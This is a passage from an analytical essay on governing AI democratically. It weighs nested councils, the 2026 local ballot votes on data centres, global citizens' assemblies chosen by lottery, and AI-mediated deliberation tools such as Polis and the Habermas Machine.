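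In *Collective Decision-Making and Supervision in a Communist Society*, Moshé Machover objects that nested councils can approve a proposal most people oppose. For example, 13 delegates whose councils are narrowly in favor could outvote 12 whose councils are overwhelmingly opposed. Under Shalom's proposal, a vote this close would send the question back to the lower councils, where a count would show that most people are against. A question also goes back if enough citizens or lower councils insist.

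A trigger based only on close votes would miss some cases. Suppose the primary councils behind a proposal pass it by 26 to 24, every council from the second level to the fifth passes it by 35 to 15, and the top council passes it by 18 to 8. None of the higher votes looks close, yet the proposal may have the support of only about 9% of the population. The other trigger would help here if the opponents noticed in time. A simpler remedy is to send the original vote counts up with the delegates, so that everyone can see the total. But the higher councils exist partly to amend proposals, and the original counts are weak evidence of what people think of an amended one. On a serious question, the safest course would be to send the final text back to everyone for a vote, which amounts to a referendum after a long discussion.

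Shalom also wants courts of randomly chosen citizens, serving staggered terms of perhaps two years, to check whether councils have violated basic rights. The courts would protect minorities from a majority but wouldn't correct a miscount of the majority.

### Councils that people have tried

The Indian state of Kerala has one of the best records of local assemblies helping to plan public spending. In 1996 its government promised local bodies 35 to 40% of its development budget and asked residents to help plan how to spend it. Open ward assemblies discussed local needs and chose representatives for a planning seminar. Volunteers then drafted projects, and elected village councils made the final choice. More than two million people attended the first round. Patrick Heller and colleagues surveyed 72 randomly chosen village governments and reported in 2007 that services had improved and that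 participation by women and lower castes had widened. Enthusiasm later faded, and many people attended mainly when the meeting would decide who received a benefit. But governments of both rival coalitions kept the system in some form, and local councils continue to plan with a share of the state's money.

Kerala's experience supports the lowest level of the pyramid but provides little evidence for the levels above it, because voters there elect the higher councils directly and the state government decides how much money to pass down.

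Delegate systems have a worse record. Russia's 1918 constitution set up a pyramid of soviets, or councils, from villages to a national congress, and gave voters the right to recall their deputies at any time. The Communist Party banned its rivals and controlled who could rise through the councils, so the right of recall meant very little. The 1936 constitution replaced indirect elections to the higher councils with direct ones, but voters still had no real choice.

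In a more recent attempt, Kurdish-led groups in north-east Syria began organising villages and neighbourhoods into communes in 2012 and linked them to district and regional councils. The communes, each chaired jointly by a man and a woman, settled local disputes and distributed subsidised bread and fuel. In 2017 residents elected chairs for about 3,700 communes, but the administration postponed elections for the highest councils and never held them. Many outside researchers concluded that the dominant party and its armed forces made the important decisions. In January 2026 Syrian government forces took much of the region, and the administration agreed to merge its institutions into the state.

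Both pyramids developed during civil wars, so they are poor evidence of how councils would work in peacetime. But they show that recall and open local meetings are not enough without rival parties, a free press and courts that the leadership doesn't control. Shalom assumes a society that has already removed most inequalities of wealth and power, and neither place had done so.

### Local votes on a global technology

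In November 2026, American towns and counties tested subsidiarity on a large scale by voting on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters took the restrictive side in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a new review requirement. The breakdown below follows Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026), a summary from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

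| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved other limits, such as zoning or a public vote on large projects | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning and other measures that favoured data centres | 6 |
| Took the restrictive side in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

Fewer than half the measures banned or paused construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the result by reporting that every place except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. He also reports that 77% of voters across the measures opposed the projects, and that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of them. Organisers told him that people complained about electricity bills in particular. Opponents also see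 a long-standing injustice in who benefits from industry and who lives with its pollution, since data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour.

Measures like these tend to appear where opponents are already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. But opposition extends beyond those places. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of people in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

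These votes succeeded as self-rule, because the people who would live with the noise, the bills and the demand for water had the final say. Grove City, Ohio, even wrote a rough version of subsidiarity into its measure, which requires voters' approval for any development there that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or takes over half a million gallons of water daily. But the votes only settled where some buildings may not go. No ballot covered whether anyone should train a powerful model, or on what conditions, so companies and national governments still decide those global questions.

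### When a local refusal moves the project

Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, argues that refusals push data centres towards places that cannot refuse, or cannot afford to. His clearest example is Boulder City, Nevada, where the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May 2026 against a data centre on city land. On 26 June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. *Boulder City Said No. The Feds Approved It Anyway* (2026), an opinion piece in Nevada News and Views, reports that city officials say they were given no chance to comment, and estimates the city's loss at $2.3 million in taxes. The neighbours might have got most of the burdens without the revenue.

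On 1 September an appeals board stopped construction of the data centre before it began. Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that appealed, credits local residents as well as environmental organisations. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* also reports that the board thought the appellants would probably succeed in showing that officials broke environmental law by relying on an old review of a solar plant. In November the city's voters refused to allow data centres on another piece of land. The federal project was still in dispute in early December, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). The board belongs to the same federal department as the bureau it overruled, so a higher level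 of government can sometimes check itself when the law gives it precise duties.

A 2025 West Virginia law took decisions about large data centres away from local governments. It covers data centres of at least 90 megawatts, according to the state's summary, *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). Under West Virginia Code's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* (2025), counties and towns may not limit a certified project in any way, including through zoning, noise rules or building inspections, though its owners still pay local taxes.

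The legislators defended this with an argument that sounds like subsidiarity. In West Virginia Code's *Data Centers* (2025), they found that the effects, including environmental ones, "transcend local borders". They were right, but this justifies moving the decision to a higher level only if that level then deals with the effects. The same text promotes the state as having the least restrictive regulation in the country. A state would meet the condition if, for example, it took over decisions about water because a river crosses several counties, and then protected the river.

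Poverty can have a similar effect without any law. Meta's $50 billion campus in Louisiana is in a parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Kump accepts that many people there welcome the project, and that it would be condescending to treat every agreement as forced.

His examples show how displacement can happen, but not how often. Boulder City's refusal came months before the November ballots, and West Virginia's law came a year before that. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that rural areas had only a quarter of the nearly 700 local restrictions proposed or in force, but two-thirds of planned new facilities. That fits Kump's account, but Tilton thinks it is too early to identify trends, and cities may have more bans simply because they have hosted data centres for longer. Some refused projects may never be built anywhere. Others may face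 state limits, since Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for statewide pauses.

### The case for starting locally

Some writers would build AI governance locally before attempting anything worldwide. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach "AI localism". They wrote before a summit in Paris at which several groups were promoting a global citizens' assembly on AI, and they thought the money for such an assembly would do more good if spent locally.

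Verhulst and Chwalisz object to a global assembly mainly because no public authority at that level has "teeth", so nobody has to act on what the members recommend. They also expect the recommendations to be vague. An earlier global assembly on climate produced seven general statements, one of which asked all governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, and Verhulst and Chwalisz could find little concrete effect. They think local bodies know how a hospital or school will use a system, earn trust because residents can see the results, and can connect discussion to somebody with power to decide. Verhulst's research group maintains a database that lists 153 examples.

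In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, by contrast, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that a global assembly could bring the public into a debate that competing governments dominate. Localism can't easily address that competition. A city can decide whether its schools use an AI model, but not how carefully a company on another continent tested it, and a country that imposes costly tests alone may worry about falling behind.

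The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Verhulst and Chwalisz describe their approach as a complement to global rules, and they propose, among other things, assemblies on EU law, which covers about 450 million people. Global assemblies can also invite communities to hold their own meetings on the same question. The argument for localism is stronger on how to use AI, because local bodies can already act on that. It is weakest on how companies develop the most capable models, since the lowest level that could handle that effectively is probably a group of powerful states, if anyone could make them comply.

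### Which level should decide about the river site

Applied to the invented data centre, subsidiarity divides the decision more finely than a split between the valley and the world.

| Question | Lowest level likely to handle it well | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, traffic and building height | The town | The effects stay nearby |
| Water drawn from the river and returned to it | The river basin | People and fish downstream bear the effects |
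| Power supply and who pays for new lines | The region that shares the grid | All its customers may face higher bills |
| Help for workers who lose clients | Each country | National governments run tax and benefit systems |
| Safety tests for the model | Most states able to host such training | The company could otherwise move |
| Whether the site goes ahead at all | Disputed | The two grounds for subsidiarity pull apart |

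On the last question, self-rule favours giving the town a veto, because its residents would live beside the buildings for decades. Effectiveness gives a less certain answer, because if the wider region needs the site and every town refuses, the region goes without it. But permission to train a model doesn't establish a public need for it. Under Follesdal's burden of argument, a regional government should therefore have to show why this valley must accept the building, and a company's wish for cheap water wouldn't be a sufficient reason.

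Displacement needs a remedy other than overruling the town. Kump favours common minimum terms for every site, with local decisions made on top of them. A state or national government could require any developer to pay for its own grid upgrades, publish its water use and sign no secret agreements with officials, while each town could still ask for more or refuse. Supporters of local control object that whoever sets the minimum can also set a maximum, as West Virginia's legislators did. A constitutional rule allowing higher levels to add protections but not to forbid stricter local ones would answer most of that objection, but it would let some useful projects fail. If the town by the river then refused, the company could still look for a poorer one, but it would have to meet the same minimum terms there.

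## Global assemblies chosen by lottery

Some reformers would put questions that no local council can settle, such as how carefully companies should test their AI models, to a small group of people picked at random from the whole world. Choosing people by lottery is called sortition. Ancient Athens used it to fill its juries and the council that prepared business for its main assembly. Today organisers use it to fill citizens' assemblies, which study an issue and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the state allow abortion much more widely, and voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum the following year.

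Civil society groups have convened assemblies chosen by lottery from the world's population, one on the climate in 2021 and another on food and climate in 2026. Both could only make recommendations.

### How a global lottery works

Nobody keeps a list of everyone alive, so organisers cannot simply draw names. Both assemblies drew places first and people afterwards. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, their evaluation of the 2021 assembly, explain how this worked, and Global Citizens’ Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* gives the organisers' plan for 2026. The steps were much the same:

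1. A computer program picked random points on a map of the world, with better odds for crowded places. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), the 2021 organisers used NASA's data on population density. Their 100 points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States.
2. The organisers looked for a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host".
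3. Each host recruited a handful of willing people, ideally by knocking on doors or approaching strangers in the street. In 2021 this produced a pool of 675.
4. A second program picked one person for each point, so that the whole group resembled the world's population in age, sex and education. In 2021 it also balanced people who thought climate change was a global crisis against people who did not.
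5. The hosts arranged whatever their member needed to take part, such as an internet connection and a translator. Each member in 2021 received $600.
6. Members met online, mostly in small groups, with a facilitator to run the discussion and a notetaker to record it. The 2021 groups had between four and six members. Everyone also met together in plenary sessions.

The second program can balance only the characteristics it measures. Everyone in the pool had already agreed to give up many evenings to an unfamiliar project, so any group it selected probably included few people with no spare time or no interest in the subject.

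Many hosts in 2021 also couldn't follow the recruitment rules. They were supposed to find people at least two steps removed from them, but some invited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places. Hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to invite strangers to a political event, and one in a Latin American city thought approaching people in the street was dangerous: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no." People who already knew a campaigning organisation therefore had a better chance of selection, and they may have cared more about the environment than their neighbours did.

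The 2021 map lottery missed some of the places most exposed to climate change, including Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands. The 2026 organisers responded by requiring at least 60 countries and slightly raising the odds for the most vulnerable ones. This made the chances less equal and moved the lottery a little towards Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view that people with more at stake should have more say.

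### The 2021 assembly: diverse people and a narrow discussion

The 100 members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks considering how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They watched recorded talks by experts, discussed them in their groups and wrote the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. The organisers presented a draft at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and the members revised it afterwards.

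Curato and colleagues observed sessions, read transcripts, analysed surveys of the members and interviewed 63 people, according to their appendix (the main text says 48). Only 13 were members, and the researchers mostly chose people who lived in difficult conditions. Their stories show how the assembly could fail people, but not how often it did. The evaluation was quite critical, though not fully independent, because Nicole Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and the university centre where she works was a founding partner.

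Balancing the membership brought it within two percentage points of world estimates on three measures: half the members were women, about a third had never attended school or had left before the age of twelve, and 60% thought climate change was a global crisis.

The range of opinion in the discussions was much narrower. The evaluators compared members' statements with the positions they knew from academic work on climate politics. Most members wanted fairer and faster action within existing political and economic systems. Hardly anyone attacked capitalism or the pursuit of economic growth, and members said little about adapting to a warmer climate, although this matters a great deal to poor countries. Nobody denied that climate change was a serious problem, even though 32% had told recruiters that it was not a global crisis.

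The evaluators suspect that the expert committee contributed to this by choosing to concentrate on what governments could do within five years, which left little room for more radical ideas. That is plausible, but a lack of anti-capitalists in a random sample of humanity isn't strong evidence of steering, because positions common in academic journals may be rare elsewhere. The missing sceptics are more puzzling. Some may have changed their minds or kept quiet. Others may never have been sceptics, since many members felt they had known too little about climate change to answer the recruiters' question properly.

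Members clearly learned a lot, and 97% of those who answered a survey called the experience very or quite valuable. But many treated the assembly as a class. They saw the facilitator as a teacher and the experts as the people with the answers, and they had few chances to question those experts because most of the talks were recordings. One member from central Africa trusted what the experts and facilitators said but nothing from fellow members. Politeness also limited discussion. A member from south-east Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island but stayed silent to avoid offending a Chinese member.

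As a result, the members rarely argued about costs. The declaration recommended making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. In the groups the evaluators observed, members supported this on grounds of fairness but did not look closely at how the law would work or whether it would be effective. They were most engaged when they made videos about how the crisis affected their own lives, which suggests that the format was part of the problem.

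Language made all of this harder. The organisers used English as the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Translators sometimes reduced a member's long remarks to a sentence. One member who understood Hindi noticed a translator giving opinions that the speaker had not expressed. After COP26, organisers asked members to compare its results with the assembly's declaration on the spot, using a machine translation. An English speaker objected that this was unfair to members who had been unable to follow the news coverage, and the facilitator gave the group more time.

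Equal treatment also left some members with a far heavier burden than others. A woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Members in conflict zones or with unreliable electricity spent part of the $600 on equipment or a safe place to connect.

It was often unclear who was responsible for what. A host in western Asia told the evaluators, "I don't know who's in charge." Ten people led the project, six of them based in Europe, while 85% of the assembly members came from the global South. No independent board oversaw the leaders or handled complaints. Some payments came late, and the evaluators heard of isolated cases in which members did not receive their money.

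The evaluators found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, praised it, and its organisers spoke at five events in the part of COP26 reserved for accredited participants. But no government had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it. The organisers knew more about running public discussions than about climate negotiations, and they had expected institutions to ignore the recommendations. Members may not have understood this, because the website advertised an assembly "to influence COP 26". The assembly's question was also so broad that it produced the kind of general statements Verhulst and Chwalisz complain about, which negotiators could not easily act on.

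### The 2026 assembly: more specific recommendations

The Global Assembly on Food and Climate brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries between 17 January and 14 March 2026. They met online 14 times, for three hours each time. The organisers asked them what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food to ensure everyone has enough while tackling climate change. The members agreed on 22 "calls to action".

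*How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) reports that each of the assembly's calls had at least 85% support. Rich Wilson, who wrote it, works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the groups behind the assembly, so its results are organisers' claims. One call asks governments to reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices instead of rewarding the volume of production. Members also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Support for that position moved by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities. Members rejected the idea that shoppers should bear the main burden, and called for binding standards and penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests.

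A 29-point shift amounts to about 30 of the 105 members. Wilson says that nobody engineered it and that people get there by themselves when they have time and evidence. It may well be true that nobody engineered the shift, but that doesn't show that people got there by themselves. Someone had to choose the evidence, and organisers can influence a group through that choice without intending to. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the materials, researchers would need at least one comparison group, such as similar people who read the same materials but never met.

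The high level of agreement could mean either that members found solutions most of them really wanted or that they were as reluctant to disagree as many members had been in 2021. The subsidy proposal counts somewhat in favour of the 2026 assembly, because it is precise enough that a finance ministry could calculate its cost and reject it.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | More than 60 |
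| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours over 8 weeks |
| Result | A declaration of broad principles | 22 calls, some quite specific |
| Official connection | Speaking slots at COP26 | Support from Brazil, which presided over COP30 |
| Who reported the findings | Researchers with some ties to the organisers | The organisers |

The later assembly had a narrower question, a wider range of countries and a government's support. It also had a third less time, which is a drawback if the main weakness in 2021 was too little discussion. A critical evaluation like the one of the 2021 assembly would be the best evidence on whether members argued more and whether translation improved. The organisers' account is more favourable than Curato's in almost every respect, but this may be as much because the organisers wrote it as because the assembly was better.

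### What 105 people can represent

Organisers often describe these groups as a small version of the world's population. How accurate could that be if everything went perfectly? Suppose they drew *n* people completely at random from all of humanity, and a share *p* of them supported a proposal. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 105 people who are evenly split, this is 0.096, or about 10 percentage points either way. In about 95 of 100 such draws, the group's share would be within 10 points of the whole population's.

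| People drawn at random | Margin of error if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|
| 18 (India's members in 2021) | 23 points |
| 105 | 10 points |
| 420 | 5 points |
| 1,067 | 3 points |

A 55% majority in an ideal assembly could therefore easily be a minority in the world. For 85% support, the margin is about seven points, so even the low end, 78%, would be a large majority. Sampling error is a good reason to ignore an assembly's close votes, but it gives little reason to doubt the 22 calls.

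The bigger doubts concern the formula's assumptions that everyone drawn takes part, which was far from true, and that each person's opinion is independent of the others. Members who spend 42 hours together with the same experts and materials influence one another, so their 105 final opinions are closer to a single experimental result than to 105 independent ones. Another assembly with different experts might have reached different conclusions. Running three or four assemblies on the same question at once would show how much the conclusions depend on such differences, and would probably teach organisers more than making one assembly four times larger.

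Small peoples will usually have no members in the assembly. In a purely random draw of 105, a people that makes up 1% of humanity, about 82 million, would have no member roughly one time in three. A people of eight million would have no member nine times out of ten. Quotas can guarantee places for only a few of the thousands of such groups.

Individuals get very little say from a lottery too. The translator abroad would have roughly the same chance as anyone else of a seat in an assembly on AI, about one in 60 million. Whether the translator should accept the assembly's result then depends on whether its members can speak for everyone else.

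### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving assemblies chosen by lottery the power to make binding decisions. In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she says this would require other citizens to defer blindly to the assemblies.

Suppose a global assembly had the authority to decide whether companies may train very large models, and allowed it. A supporter might tell the translator to accept the decision because the members were people like the translator who had taken the time to study the question. Lafont thinks these two reasons conflict. The members resemble the public when the assembly begins, before they have studied anything. By the end, what they learned has changed their minds, so their opinions no longer resemble the public's. The members also disagree with each other, and the translator doesn't know which of them share the translator's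 values or whether those members voted with the majority. The translator also can't remove any of the members.

Supporters see the 29-point shift in 2026 as proof that the assembly worked. But if the members began with roughly the world's views on industrial farming, the shift moved them away from those views, and everyone else would be living under rules based on arguments they had never heard. Lafont believes that citizens govern themselves only if they can accept the laws as reasonable, so she thinks reformers have to persuade the wider public, however long it takes. She also expects that a public that has not changed its mind will not comply.

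One reply is that both global assemblies were only advisory. Lafont accepts advisory assemblies. She thinks they can usefully show the public how its opinion might change with more information, challenge officials who claim popular support, or start a debate on a new technology before most people have formed a view. An assembly on AI would fit this last use well. But the organisers want their assemblies to have real influence, and the objection becomes more serious as that influence grows.

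The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who would give lottery-chosen assemblies a central role in making law, points out that voters also defer to the people they elect, who decide many matters that never came up in the campaign. Lafont can answer that voters at least choose a party whose general aims they know, and can vote it out. This answer works well for a national parliament but less well for the UN, where the translator can't vote for the diplomats or choose a party. The translator would give up very little by deferring to an assembly instead of to those diplomats.

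Deference can also be less blind if voters can read an assembly's findings and then decide for themselves. In Oregon, a panel of voters chosen by lottery has studied some of the proposals on the ballot and written a short statement of its findings for the official voters' guide. Ireland's referendum worked in much the same way on a larger scale. There is no global referendum, however, and hardly any global news coverage that could replace the voters' guide. Curato and colleagues found only 56 online articles in English about the 2021 assembly.

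Lafont's argument seems convincing against a global assembly that makes binding decisions, but it has little force against one that only gives advice, as long as governments don't treat 85% support among the assembly's members as 85% support among the world's population.

### Who chooses the question

Even an advisory assembly can mislead people if someone else chooses what it discusses. In 2021 the organisers picked the topic, and a committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the reading material. The reading material focused on cutting emissions. Most members came from regions that have done least to cause climate change and may suffer most from it, so they might well have preferred to spend more time on adaptation. In 2026 the choice of food as the topic reflected Brazil's position as a major food producer. The organisers also campaign for permanent global assemblies,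 which gives them a reason to want each one to look harmonious and successful.

Their defenders can say that somebody sets the agenda in every institution. Governments control most of the timetable in many parliaments, and an assembly with no agenda would spend its 42 hours choosing one. In 2021 an open question led to vague recommendations and a narrow discussion, although open questions seem to give members more freedom. Narrow questions are easier to answer usefully, but they give more power to whoever writes them.

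The German-speaking region of Belgium has a promising way to keep politicians and campaigners from having the final word on an assembly's topic. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies, has chosen the topics for new ones. A global version could let the members of one assembly choose the subject of the next. Organisers could also ask critics of the project to nominate some of the experts. Funders would still have influence after both changes, because they could decline to fund a topic they dislike.

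### Docking and the Citizens' Track on AI

Docking means connecting an assembly to an official body that receives its results and may act on them. The 2021 assembly had only a presence at a conference. The 2026 assembly had a stronger connection, because Brazil's COP30 presidency supported it and belongs to a coalition that endorses the effort to bring the calls into UN climate talks. Docking is much stronger in the Belgian region, where parliament must debate an assembly's recommendations with its members and explain any it rejects. A duty to reply seems a sensible aim for a global assembly. Governments would still decide, which answers Lafont's objection, but they would find it harder to ignore the results.

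The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to build such connections for AI. Its white paper appeared on 6 July 2026, when governments opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the paper was written by people from the university, the campaign group Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the effects of data and AI) and Iswe. The Swiss foreign ministry was one of the initial funders.

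The plan has three parts: public involvement in global institutions, local discussions in many countries, and "docking points" that connect the two. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, describes docking points as spaces where leaders commit to hear, consider and engage with the conclusions of these discussions. This is weaker than a duty to reply, since a government could listen and do nothing. The white paper also recommends that funders pay for local meetings and discussions across borders, and that practitioners produce good learning materials.

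Much of the local work would take place in community assemblies, which anyone can organise using shared materials. Both global assemblies had them alongside the main group. For example, after the 2026 assembly, one member, Anna Mbabazi, continued the discussion in her village in Uganda. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes community assemblies from short community conversations, which need less preparation, and from formal citizens' assemblies, which need much more. Because people choose to come, community assemblies can't show what the wider population thinks. But they can involve far more people than a lottery, and they partly answer Lafont, who wants the rest of the public to have the discussion too.

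The campaign has published a case book of more than 80 projects from the past five years in which members of the public discussed AI, with over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries. The case book is good evidence that people are willing to take part, but weaker evidence that anyone acts on what they say, because the projects' organisers supplied many of the examples and had little reason to send in failures.

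Progress since July has mostly been preparation. At the end of that month, Tim Davies reported in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) that the next steps had no dedicated budget. He was designing a small unit to run the project and looking for money. In September the campaign held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. It had also sent the UN its recommendations for the next Dialogue, so it was still asking for docking points at that stage. The website lists about thirty supporting organisations, mostly charities, research groups and universities.

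The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* schedules for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. Geneva will host an international AI summit the same year. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the Dialogue. The United Nations reported that the first Dialogue attracted 1,532 written submissions and more than 3,000 participants, so another few hundred documents could easily be overlooked. For a docking point to work, somebody will have to condense hundreds of discussions in dozens of languages into something delegates can read in an afternoon, without doing to whole communities what some translators did to individual members in 2021.

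## AI that helps large groups deliberate

Condensing hundreds of community discussions for UN delegates is one case of a much older problem, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin describes as a trilemma. Supporters of democracy want political equality, so that everyone's view counts the same, as well as mass participation and deliberation, in which people weigh reasons before they decide. Fishkin argues that institutions that achieve two of these usually sacrifice the third.

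A national election with high turnout treats voters equally, but few of them study the issues together. An open online forum lets anyone join an argument, but people with time and confidence dominate it. An assembly chosen by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat and its members time to think, but nearly everyone else is left out.

Large groups struggle to deliberate largely because speaking takes time. If 100 people speak for three minutes each, one round takes five hours. A million people would need almost six years without a break. Organisers could split the million into small groups, but then no group would hear what the others had said. AI mediation is meant to solve this problem by summarising views from across a group and drafting statements that its members may endorse.

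Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, identify three jobs AI can do at little extra cost per person: prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating discussions. They want people to keep making the judgements. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, arguing that machines can already read everything, so the remaining limit is human attention. That would save time, but people would no longer have to listen to each other's reasons, which is much of the point of deliberating.

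### Polis: finding agreement in votes

Polis is the software behind pol.is, the site that both Kashtan and Zanganehpour mention. Participants see statements of up to 140 characters, one at a time, and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to anyone, which makes it hard to start an argument.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the three steps by which the software groups people who voted alike:

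1. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions in which voters differ most. This turns hundreds of votes per person into a position on a simple map.
3. A clustering algorithm puts people who are close together on the map into the same group.

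Polis finds statements that bridge the groups by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for groups with few votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the data centre by the river, and the software divides them into a group of 900 and a group of 100.

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site should go ahead as planned | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
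| The company should publish its water use every month | 75% | 80% | 75.5% | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 |

An ordinary poll would put the first statement on top. Polis puts the second there, because both groups support it.

This gives the group of 100 as much influence over the score as the group of 900, so the score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The platform can report only two to five groups, however many camps exist. It also starts each calculation from the results of the previous one, so researchers cannot reproduce the groups it reported, even with the complete voting record. *Computational Challenges* adds that some people end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

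The organisers have a lot of influence too. They write the opening statements, decide which new ones to allow and choose whom to invite. The typical participant has access to fewer than half the statements. Gelauff recommends that organisers re-analyse the votes after a conversation closes. That seems a minimum precaution before anyone tells a government that the public is divided into three groups. He also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the Polis summary.

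### The Habermas Machine: drafting what people might agree on

Polis can only find agreement that somebody has already put into words. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to write new statements, and named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it takes about five people through one question in a quarter of an hour:

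1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. Another model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The machine holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The people rank these statements themselves, then privately write criticisms of the one that comes top.
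6. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The people rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants never talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who visits each side in a separate room.

### A toy election with three people and three drafts

Suppose three people give their opinions on the model that the company wants to train by the river, and the machine writes only three drafts:

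- **Draft A:** the company may train the model.
- **Draft B:** the company may train it if independent experts test it before release.
- **Draft C:** the company may not train it.

The machine predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townsperson hoping for a job | A | B | C |
| Translator abroad | C | B | A |
| User who relies on such models | B | A | C |

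Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a tie. The machine instead compares the drafts in pairs. The translator and the user both prefer B to A, so B wins 2–1. The townsperson and the user both prefer B to C, so B wins again and becomes the group statement.

In larger elections, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all sixteen.

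The election depends on accurate predictions. Suppose the machine gets the translator's first choice right but swaps the other two, predicting C, A, B. The townsperson and the translator now appear to prefer A to B, and A also beats C by 2–1. A becomes the group statement, although the translator likes it least. The machine could easily make such a mistake about someone who writes in a second language or explains their views badly. In the experiments, people ranked several statements themselves, so they could reject a bad one, but they could not vote for a draft the machine had already discarded.

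### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one randomly chosen member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

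The human mediators were amateurs who wrote alone and without a round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional who could question people face to face. The difference in speed is more impressive, because the machine took seconds where the humans took minutes, and no human could do the same job for a thousand opinions.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points (60% minus 40%), and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person in 25 doing so. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

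A further 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change, so merely seeing other views can't explain the effect. But the mediator doesn't have to be an AI. Opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure caused much of the convergence.

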